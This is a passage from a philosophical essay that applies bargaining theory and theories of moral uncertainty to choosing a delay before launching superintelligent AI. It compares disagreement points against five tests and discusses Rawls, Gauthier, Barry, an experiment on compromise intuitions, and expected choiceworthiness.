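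Each side's chance of winning replaces credence here. Tomasik finds the same idea in the work of the political scientist James Fearon on war, who argues that two fully informed states should always prefer a settlement that roughly reflects each one's chance of victory. In the worked example, if the group that favours speed has a 70 percent chance of winning control of the launch date, the Nash delay is 11.4 years. Equal weights are appropriate because the fallback already reflects the difference in power.

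A contest is a plausible prediction of what would follow failed talks between parties or governments, but it is a poor standard of fairness because the chance of winning depends on money, votes and weapons. Tomasik accepts that compromises of this kind come down to "might makes right" and sees no way to avoid this. He also notes that a movement that expects to grow has reason to delay a deal, much as a start-up's founders may refuse an early offer for the company.

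Overconfidence can prevent a deal. If each side in the worked example believes it has a 70 percent chance of winning, both still prefer any delay between 13.6 and 16.0 years to the contest. If each believes it has a 75 percent chance, there is no delay that both prefer to the contest. Some goals also make a contest more attractive than a compromise. Tomasik gives the example of someone who thinks the value of a happy brain grows with the square of its size, so they would rather have an even chance of all the matter in the universe than half of it for certain.

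### What is half of a launch date?

Plant proposes dividing a person's resources between her theories according to her credence in each, which avoids both the lottery and the contest. In Lloyd's version, the theories' representatives own their shares and can trade them. The fallback is the combined result of each representative using its own share.

Kaczmarek and colleagues illustrate this with Jane, who is equally torn between total utilitarianism, on which more happy people make the world better, and anti-natalism, on which creating people is wrong. If each theory's representative spends half of her savings on its favourite cause, one half pays for fertility treatment and the other for contraception. The effects cancel out, and the result scores 0 on both theories. Donating all the money for malaria nets would score 3 on both, so the representatives agree to do that.

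Trades can also extend across decisions, as in Jenny's case. In one of Lloyd's examples, two theories have equal shares of a budget that arrives in two parts, and trading control of the parts raises each theory's score from 750 to 1,100. A person torn over AI might similarly use one view to choose the launch date and the other to decide how to spend her money.

But the division has to make sense before anyone can trade. Kaczmarek and colleagues say that proportional giving is attractive partly because the charities in their main example neither help nor hinder each other. An early launch, by contrast, prevents the rest of the world from waiting. The table shows what an equal division could mean if the world has only one launch date.

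| What the two views divide equally | Result without a deal | Nash delay (years) |
|---|---|---|
| The years between their favourite dates | Launch after 19.2 years | 19.2 |
| The difference in launch risk between those dates | Launch after 10.8 years | 10.8 |
| Computing power, if half is enough to launch on the living's favourite date | Launch after 4.3 years | 4.3 |
| Computing power, if a launch needs both halves | No launch | 9.7 |
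| The chance to choose the date | Launch after 4.3 or 34.1 years, by lot | 14.7 |

The first two rows both split the same disagreement in half but measure it differently. In the third row, the longtermists' half of the computing power is useless to them because they cannot use it to stop a launch. In the fourth, each side has a veto. Giving each side half therefore defines a fallback only after someone has decided what half means and whether one side can act alone.

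Lloyd suggests lottery tickets for choices that a person cannot divide, as do Kaczmarek and colleagues. This leads back to the random dictator point, but the representatives can still agree in advance to avoid the gamble. In one case, a rescuer can block either of two flooding mineshafts, one with giraffes and the other with canaries, or leave both open and save some of each. A coin toss between the two shafts is worth 15 on one theory and 7.5 on the other, while leaving both open is worth 16 and 8, so the representatives agree to leave both open.

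When no such agreement is possible, the rescuer would have to follow the lottery. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree about whether that is acceptable. One finds it plausible and another finds it wildly unattractive, so they also offer a version in which the person takes the option most likely to win. The question need not arise for launch dates, because both sides prefer a fixed date of 14.7 years to the lottery.

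Lloyd adds that earlier bargains should not bind a person who has since changed her mind. She should recalculate as if she had always held her present credences and evidence. If her credence in the person-affecting view fell from 50 to 30 percent during the wait, the weighted delay in the earlier table would rise from 14.7 years to 20.8. This rule suits a person revising her own plans better than a treaty, since governments sign treaties partly to stop one another from reconsidering.

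### When nobody knows what the fallback will be

So far, both sides have known the odds because the formula sets them. They may also be unsure which policy would follow a breakdown. Suppose the reckless race and the 50-year pause are equally likely, and both sides will find out next month which it would be. If they wait until then to bargain, they will agree on a delay of 9.0 years if the fallback is the race and 30.5 years if it is the pause. On average, these agreements give people now alive 827 life-years and humanity a 91.3 percent chance of a good future.

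As with the uncertain trajectory, both sides can do better by replacing the gamble with a fixed date. Both prefer any certain delay between about 14 and 20 years to waiting for the news.

The choice of date is less obvious. One method is to bargain from the average of the two fallbacks, which is 494 life-years and a 67 percent chance of a good future. The Nash delay is then 12.9 years, with a 90.5 percent chance of a good future. Longtermists would do better to wait for the news, so they should reject that deal. If both sides instead treat waiting as the fallback, the Nash delay is 16.9 years. This gives 881 life-years and a 92.9 percent chance, so both gain by settling early.

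Some theorists adopt the axiom that nobody should lose by settling before the uncertainty is resolved. The example shows that the Nash solution can violate this axiom when the parties bargain from the average fallback. It does satisfy the weaker condition that moving the fallback straight towards the deal leaves the deal unchanged. According to Vartiainen, *Nash solution and uncertain disagreement points* (Chun and Thomson, 1990) uses this condition to derive the Nash solution without the independence of irrelevant alternatives, as Peters and van Damme do. *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems* (Chun, 2021) places the Nash solution in a wider family that also includes the egalitarian solution, which gives both parties equal gains. Applying the egalitarian solution here would therefore require an exchange rate between life-years and humanity's chances.

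### Deriving the fallback from axioms

Vartiainen's example of a bargain without a given fallback is a pair of roommates in the only available flat in town. If they can't agree on rules for cleaning and guests, they still have to live together, and they will end up with some arrangement that can't be determined from the description of the problem.

His answer is to choose the deal and a *reference point* together. Among all pairs of feasible outcomes in which both parties prefer the deal to the reference point, he picks the pair with the largest product of the two gains. He proves that this is the only rule that satisfies extended versions of Nash's four axioms. The deal is the ordinary Nash solution given the reference point. The reference point is the Nash solution to the reversed problem, in which the parties start at the deal and try to make themselves worse off.

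If the options in the worked example are delays of up to 50 years, the reference point is a lottery with about a 53 percent chance of immediate launch and a 47 percent chance of launch after 50 years. The agreed delay is 13.7 years. The calculation uses no credences, forecasts or legal claims, and the reference point resembles a stalemate in which either extreme might prevail.

But if a permanent ban is also on the list, it becomes the reference point because it is the worst option for both sides, and the agreed delay falls to 9.7 years. Vartiainen's extended independence axiom allows this, since it requires the outcome to stay the same after options are removed only if both the deal and the reference point remain available. Abdullah would have the same trouble as before under Vartiainen's rule, because he would fund disease eradication when there are three applications but cash transfers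 when someone also submits the rat study.

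## Whether any fallback is principled

In the worked example, the Nash delay ranges from about four years to 34 across the fallbacks considered so far, even though the risks and the two moral views stay the same. Anyone who recommends one of these delays needs a reason for choosing the fallback behind it other than that the delay seems about right.

### Five tests

The arguments for and against particular fallbacks suggest five tests:

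- *Realism.* The fallback describes what would happen without a deal.
- *Threats.* Nobody can get better terms by preparing to harm the other side.
- *Neutrality.* People can accept the fallback without first accepting either moral view.
- *Irrelevant options.* Adding an option that nobody would settle on leaves the deal unchanged.
- *Robustness.* The deal changes little if someone describes the fallback slightly differently, or revises an estimate that nobody can measure well.

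The delays in the table are Nash delays from the worked example, with equal weights.

| Fallback | Realism | Threats | Neutrality | Irrelevant options | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestrained race | Partly: competition is real, but some laws would still apply | Fails: racing more or less recklessly changes the terms | Passes: a forecast of incentives takes no moral side | Passes: unused options don't affect the forecast | Partly: a risk of 30 or 60 percent gives 5.8 or 9.0 years |
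| Current trajectory | Passes: it is the best prediction | Fails: a developer can speed up before the talks | Passes: a forecast takes no moral side | Passes: unused options don't affect the forecast | Fails: forecasts of 6 and 12 years give deals of 6 and 12 |
| One-year pause | Partly: companies have paused for weeks | Partly: developers can threaten a reckless launch afterwards | Partly: it assumes that launching needs permission and waiting does not | Passes: its length doesn't depend on other options | Passes: one year gives 5.5 years and two give 5.1 |
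| 50-year pause | Fails: no treaty exists to enforce it | Passes: neither side can change it once it is in force | Fails: only longtermists have a reason to want anything so long | Passes: its length doesn't depend on other options | Fails: 8.8 to 50 years, depending on the background hazard |
| Conditional pause | Fails: no law requires it | Partly: whoever judges safety can hold out for concessions | Fails: 1 percent is the longtermist risk limit, and 19 percent is the limit for the living | Passes: the condition mentions only risk | Fails: limits of 5 and 1 percent give 17.9 and 34 years |
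| Permanent ban | Fails: nobody can guarantee enforcement for ever | Passes: neither side can change it once it is in force | Partly: both views dislike it, but it assumes that launching needs permission | Passes: it doesn't depend on other options | Fails: 9.7 to 26 years, depending on how good a future without superintelligence would be |
| Random dictator point | Fails: nobody would draw lots, though a struggle for power can resemble a draw | Partly: a side gains by adopting a favourite that the other hates | Passes: both views enter in the same way | Partly: an extreme 60-year programme moves 14.7 years to 17.4 | Partly: changing the odds from 50 to 30 percent gives 18.7 years |
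| Overall worst case | Fails: one launch cannot be both too early and too late | Fails: a side gains by listing something terrible for the other | Passes: both views enter in the same way | Fails: listing a 100-year delay adds over two years | Fails: the answer depends on where the list ends |
| Frontier worst case | Fails: one launch cannot be both too early and too late | Partly: a harmful proposal helps only if it is efficient | Passes: both views enter in the same way | Partly: the 60-year programme moves 14.7 years to 17.8 | Partly: 14.7 or 18.2 years, depending on the background hazard |
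| Divided resources | Partly: people can divide money but not a launch date | Partly: a side can spend its share on obstruction | Partly: each way of halving a launch date suits one side better | Partly: a new use for one share can change the result | Fails: 4.3 to 19.2 years, depending on what the sides divide |
| Vartiainen's reference point | Fails: nobody would hold the lottery it describes | Fails: listing a disaster for both sides changes the terms | Passes: both views enter in the same way | Fails: listing a ban cuts 13.7 years to 9.7 | Fails: 17.9 years if the list runs to 100 years instead of 50 |

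No fallback passes every test, and the first two, realism and resistance to threats, conflict. If the fallback is whatever would really happen if the talks failed, then anyone who can change that outcome can change the terms of the deal. A fallback can pass both tests only if the parties have no influence over events after the talks fail, but developers and governments obviously have such influence.

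Counting how many tests each disagreement point passes would not identify the best one, because different parties care about different tests. Realism hardly matters for one person torn between two moral views, since there may be no fact about what would happen without a deal. In that case, the random dictator point and the frontier worst case look best, because neither fails any of the other four tests outright. Governments negotiating a real treaty, however, cannot ignore realism.

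### Two musicians

Philosophers argued about starting points in bargaining long before anyone applied bargaining theory to AI. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* (2021), Richard Braithwaite was the first professional philosopher to use game theory formally on an ethical problem. In a 1954 lecture, he imagined two bachelors in adjoining flats who can hear each other play music and want a fair way to divide the evenings. Luke plays the piano and Matthew plays the trumpet.

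Matthew and Luke would each most like to play alone, but Matthew prefers both playing at once to silence, while Luke prefers silence. Braithwaite adapted a scheme by Howard Raiffa, which Suppes (1958) describes in a review of the published lecture. The scheme first treats the two men as opponents, each trying to secure the best position relative to the other. It then moves them together to an efficient outcome that keeps their relative advantage the same. Under this scheme, Matthew gets 26 evenings for every 17 of Luke's.

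The Nash formula for a straight-line frontier gives a similar result with simpler numbers. Suppose each man gets a utility of 1 from playing alone and 0 from listening to the other. Without a deal, both play every evening, which is worth −0.4 to Luke and −0.2 to Matthew. The formula then gives Matthew (1 − 0.2 + 0.4)/2, or 60 percent of the evenings, because the noise bothers him less than it bothers Luke.

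The philosopher John Rawls objected to this in *Justice as Fairness* (1958). He called Matthew's tolerance of noise a "threat advantage" and pointed out that if Matthew were a drummer who didn't care whether Luke was playing, Braithwaite's analysis would make it fair for Matthew to play whenever he liked. The simple formula gives the same result. Playing over Luke is now worth 1 to Matthew, as much as playing alone, so no deal can improve on his fallback and he gets every evening. Rawls wrote, "To each according to his threat advantage is hardly the principle of fairness." He did not object to game theory as mathematics or as an account of how selfish people behave.

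Rawls proposed that people agree on principles for judging complaints before they know which complaints will arise. The principles bind everyone in later disputes, so each person has reason to choose as if an enemy would assign her place. Rawls thought people in this position might begin with equality and then allow inequalities that benefited everyone.

People could use this procedure to choose a fallback for disputes about technology. They might agree in advance to toss a coin between the two sides' favourite policies, which in the worked example leads to a delay of 14.7 years. But someone must first decide who takes part. Including only living people suits the person-affecting view, because future generations then count only as far as the living care about them. Including everyone who might ever exist suits the longtermist view, because people now alive are then a tiny minority. So the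 procedure is neutral between the people who take part, but the choice of who takes part favours one of the two views.

### Starting from conflict

The economist James Buchanan defended the kind of starting point that Rawls rejected. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he imagines a society without law, where people spend their effort taking things from one another and guarding what they have. According to Econlib's summary, the conflict settles into an equilibrium, which Buchanan calls the "natural distribution", and people negotiate a constitution from that starting point. They can all gain because they no longer waste resources on attack and defence.

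The natural distribution is unequal, but Buchanan argues in the chapter *Constitutional Contract* that it would be "wholly arbitrary" to assume that everyone faces the same circumstances, and just as indefensible to assume that they have equal abilities or the same preferences. A foreword to the book on Econlib describes respect for individual autonomy as his deepest concern. On this view, a philosopher who replaces people's real positions with fairer ones no longer describes an agreement those people could make.

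An AI race resembles Buchanan's anarchy, since developers spend money on getting ahead that they could save by slowing down together. But the terms of an agreement to slow down may be unfair even if people have good reason to accept them, as in the example of the burglar who threatened Ana and Ben.

In *Morals by agreement*, David Gauthier (1986) argued that the bargain must start from a position that excludes whatever people have gained by making others worse off. He rejected both Buchanan's natural distribution and the threat point, which he associated with John Harsanyi. Gauthier called his condition the *proviso*, after John Locke's requirement that someone who takes land leave "enough, and as good" for others. It makes an exception when a person can avoid worsening her own position only by worsening someone else's.

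The proviso would remove Ana's threat to attack Ben from the disagreement point, since the attack makes him worse off and does nothing to protect her. But it would not make the starting point equal. Russell Hardin explains in *Bargaining for Justice* (2009) that Gauthier's theory covers only how to divide what people gain by cooperating, beyond what each could have produced alone. Someone with greater talents or better land would still start with that advantage.

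Brian Barry thought repairs of this sort missed the main problem. The older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory and Ethics* lists him among the theorists who used such tools to formulate a social contract. In *Theories of Justice* (1989), he distinguished two ideas of justice. Under justice as mutual advantage, the terms reflect how well each party could do without an agreement. Under justice as impartiality, which Barry defended, the terms are ones nobody could reasonably reject, whatever their bargaining strength. On this view, Matthew's ability to stand the noise gives him no claim to extra evenings.

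If Barry is right, an arbitrator looking for a fair pace of AI development should ask who could reasonably reject each delay, rather than begin with a disagreement point. But a cancer patient could object to a long delay, and someone worried about extinction could object to a short one. The arbitrator would still have to weigh their objections, which count very differently under the two moral views.

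### Who makes whom worse off?

Gauthier's proviso looks promising for AI because it seems to condemn a reckless launch without requiring complete equality. To apply it, we need a baseline for judging whether an action makes someone worse off, and Gauthier uses what would have happened if the person acting had been absent.

One case is a developer who alone could build superintelligence. Without it, people now alive can expect 40 more years on average. In the worked example, launching immediately with a 30 percent risk of killing everyone raises that average to 980 years and the chance of a good long-term future from zero to 70 percent. Measured by averages, the launch is better on both views. But if it goes badly, it kills people who would otherwise have lived, including some who had little to gain. A person with 40 years left who would gain only ten more from a successful launch could expect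 an average of 35 years with the launch, five fewer than without it.

If one of several developers disappeared, another would launch anyway, perhaps with fewer precautions. Each developer can therefore say that it has made nobody worse off, even though everyone would be safer if all of them held back.

The same test applies to a government that enforces a delay. Suppose developers would launch after 4.3 years on their own, but the government makes them wait 14.7 years. People now alive lose about 100 life-years on average, while the chance of a good future rises from 80 to 92 percent. On the person-affecting view, the government has made people worse off, whereas on the longtermist view it has prevented developers from making people worse off.

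Within the range of efficient delays, any change of date is worse on one of the two views. We therefore cannot use the rule to determine who has taken advantage of whom until someone specifies the date from which to measure, but we wanted the rule to supply that date.

It is also unclear whom the proviso means by "others". If humanity dies out, the people who would have been born later never exist, so they have no position that anyone could worsen. A long delay changes who meets whom and when they have children, so most people born long afterwards would not have existed without it and could not say that it made them worse off. Taken literally, the proviso protects particular people, which is close to assuming the person-affecting view. A longtermist could rewrite it to protect the prospects of whoever comes to exist, but then it assumes the opposing view.

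The rule does settle some cases. A launch with a 60 percent risk is worse on both views than one on the same day with a 30 percent risk, so racers who skip precautions are not entitled to use the reckless race as the fallback, unless they can invoke the exception for protecting their own position. Using the careful launch as the fallback instead makes the deal less cautious, reducing the Nash delay from 9.0 years to 5.8.

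### Is the dependence a defect?

An undecided person should be able to use a theory of moral uncertainty to work out what to do from how likely she thinks each moral view is and what each view implies. Bargaining theory also requires a disagreement point, or fallback, which neither her credences nor the views provide. In the worked example, a person with equal credence in both views should wait 5.8 years if the fallback is an immediate launch and 30.5 years if it is a 50-year pause, even though her moral beliefs are the same in both cases. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede that no way of identifying the disagreement point seems uniquely compelling.

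She could also let the two views bargain over the fallback. The person-affecting view might favor the two-year trajectory, and the longtermist view the 50-year pause. But that bargaining would need its own fallback in case the views could not agree, and choosing it would raise the same problem.

One reply is that different tasks call for different fallbacks. A diplomat predicting the terms of a treaty should use a forecast of what would happen without it. An arbitrator trying to be fair should exclude threats, and a person weighing moral theories can choose a formula. This answers the complaint that the word "disagreement" has to cover all these cases. It is less helpful to the person weighing moral theories, who still has to choose among several formulas. It also doesn't help a minister who wants the same number to be both a prediction and a fair compromise.

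She could instead report the results for every reasonable fallback. This is honest, but it may not narrow the choice much. The six fallbacks in the worked example give Nash delays from 5.1 to 30.5 years. Even without bargaining, both views imply that the delay should be between 4.3 and 34.1 years, so the reported range covers 85 percent of the years in dispute.

She needs a further principle to narrow the range. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, faces a similar problem with competing bargaining solutions. He suggests that if several solutions are legitimate, each party should get at least the worst outcome that any of them would give that party. No party could then truthfully complain that every legitimate solution would have treated them better. Applied to fallbacks instead of solutions, however, this guarantee permits every delay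 from 5.1 to 30.5 years.

A stricter requirement is that each side should do at least as well from the deal as from a coin toss over who decides. In Rachmilevitch's version, the winner of the toss gets the largest gain possible and the loser gets only the disagreement utility, so the requirement changes with the fallback. If the toss is instead between the two sides' favourite dates, the requirement permits only delays from 9.9 to 21.0 years, whatever the fallback. That rules out the deals reached when the fallback is an immediate launch, the reckless race or the 50-year pause. But it also gives special status to the expected result of that toss, the random dictator point, and someone who prefers a different fallback need not accept this.

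### An experiment on compromise

Some researchers think the fallback is a minor detail. In *Intuitions of Compromise*, Moore, Choi and Levine (2024) asked people to choose the "best compromise" among three health policies affecting three groups of equal size. The policies reduced waiting times, travel times or the cost of a visit, or added years of life. In the main set of questions, each group's benefit was 1, 51 or 101 units.

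In a sample question, the policies cut the average cost of a visit by these amounts:

| Policy | First group | Second group | Third group | Total | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51 | $1 | $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1 | $101 | $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51 | $51 | $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

A rule that adds up benefits selects the second policy, and the Nash product selects the third. Such disagreements occurred in only 162 of 19,657 possible questions, so Moore and colleagues deliberately sampled them. They recruited adults in the United States through an online labour market. About a fifth of applicants passed a test on reading the charts, and 102 people took part in each version of the study. Some saw bar charts whose areas represented the totals, some saw three-dimensional boxes whose volumes represented the products, and others saw both or neither.

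| Charts | Chose the Nash option | Chose the highest total |
|---|---|---|
| Areas | 165 of 216 (76%) | 26 of 216 (12%) |
| Volumes | 145 of 216 (67%) | 38 of 216 (18%) |
| Both | 158 of 216 (73%) | 24 of 216 (11%) |
| Neither | 116 of 216 (54%) | 37 of 216 (17%) |

Random guessing would give each option a third of the answers. People whose charts showed the totals had the strongest preference for the Nash option, so the charts did not simply lead them to it. People who saw only numbers had more difficulty. Even when both rules favoured the same policy, they chose it in only 56 of 132 answers.

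These results support the Nash product as an account of what people find fair, but they are not evidence that the fallback is unimportant. Moore and colleagues write that they do not consider specifying one "a significant assumption", because anyone who can assign utilities to the available actions can also assign them to doing nothing. But they kept the disagreement point at the bottom of the scale throughout, so they did not test the effect of moving it.

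Moving the disagreement point can reverse the answer to the sample question. Suppose that if the groups fail to agree, a visit will cost each of them $30 more. The gains from the second policy are then 31, 131 and 131, and the gains from the third are 81 each. The products are 531,991 and 531,441, so maximizing the Nash product now favors the second policy, as maximizing the total does. The extra cost is the same for every group, but it makes the first group's small benefit matter less, because all three groups now gain at least $31 by agreeing.

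Doing nothing is also easier to define for a health department than for the pace of AI. Visits presumably cost the same as before if the department adopts none of the policies, whereas other people keep building AI even when the two sides in the dispute do nothing.

### Adding up the stakes instead

The main alternative to bargaining is to *maximize expected choiceworthiness*, which means weighting each theory's scores by credence and adding them up. A person who does this needs no fallback, because only the differences between options matter. Adding 100 points to every option's score under both theories would not change her choice.

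But she does need an exchange rate between life-years and the chance of a good future. She can use the weight *w* from the worked example, which is the number of life-years per person that a good future is worth. With equal credence, the best delay rises from 4.9 years if *w* is 100 to 24.4 years if it is 10,000 and about 33 years if it is 100,000. The choice of exchange rate therefore changes the best delay about as much as the choice of fallback did.

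The choice of fallback implies an exchange rate between the two sides' stakes. At the Nash solution, a small change of date raises one side's gain and lowers the other's by the same percentage. The ratio of the gains is therefore an exchange rate, and a person who used it to add up the stakes would choose the same date. Rachmilevitch relies on a general form of this result, which he credits to Harsanyi (1959). The table shows the rate that each fallback implies in the worked example.

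| Fallback | Nash delay (years) | Implied value of *w* (life-years) |
|---|---|---|
| Launch now | 5.8 | 260 |
| Reckless race | 9.0 | 910 |
| Permanent ban | 9.7 | 1,070 |
| Random dictator point | 14.7 | 2,600 |
| 50-year pause | 30.5 | 35,000 |

Someone who bargains from a 50-year pause thus implicitly values humanity's future, in life-years, over 130 times as much as someone who bargains from an immediate launch. Moore and colleagues similarly write that the Nash product also compares theories, along the Pareto frontier. People who bargain don't have to state an exchange rate at the outset, but the fallback then determines one for them.

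This gives the undecided person a way to check a fallback. If she is sure that 35,000 life-years is far too much, she has a reason to distrust the 50-year pause. If she has no idea what the rate should be, neither the table nor expected choiceworthiness will help her.

Setting the rate by counting lives, the obvious method, brings back the problem of fanaticism, because *w* becomes so large that even 1 percent credence in longtermism gives a delay of practically 34.1 years. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively conclude against bargaining, but they consider it somewhat less prone to fanaticism and think this is the most plausible reason to resist their conclusion.

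Another way is to rescale the theories so that the gap between the best and worst options is the same under each. If only options on the Pareto frontier count, this makes *w* about 2,600 and the delay 14.7 years, the same as with the random dictator point. If every delay up to 50 years counts, the chosen delay is about 14 years, and extending the range to 100 years raises it to about 16.5. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt observe that irrelevant options cause the same problem for this kind of averaging as for bargaining, and that the same remedy applies.

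A person could avoid both fallbacks and exchange rates by following whichever theory she finds most likely. She would then launch after 4.3 years if she had 51 percent credence in the person-affecting view, but after 34.1 years if she had 49 percent. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reject this approach because it ignores how much is at stake on each theory, and because the answer can change if she splits her favourite theory into two versions.

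Expected choiceworthiness is the better method for someone who has a considered opinion about how the stakes compare, since she can state that opinion and others can challenge it. It is less useful to two governments, because neither has to accept the other's comparison of the stakes, but each can estimate what will happen if they fail to sign an agreement.
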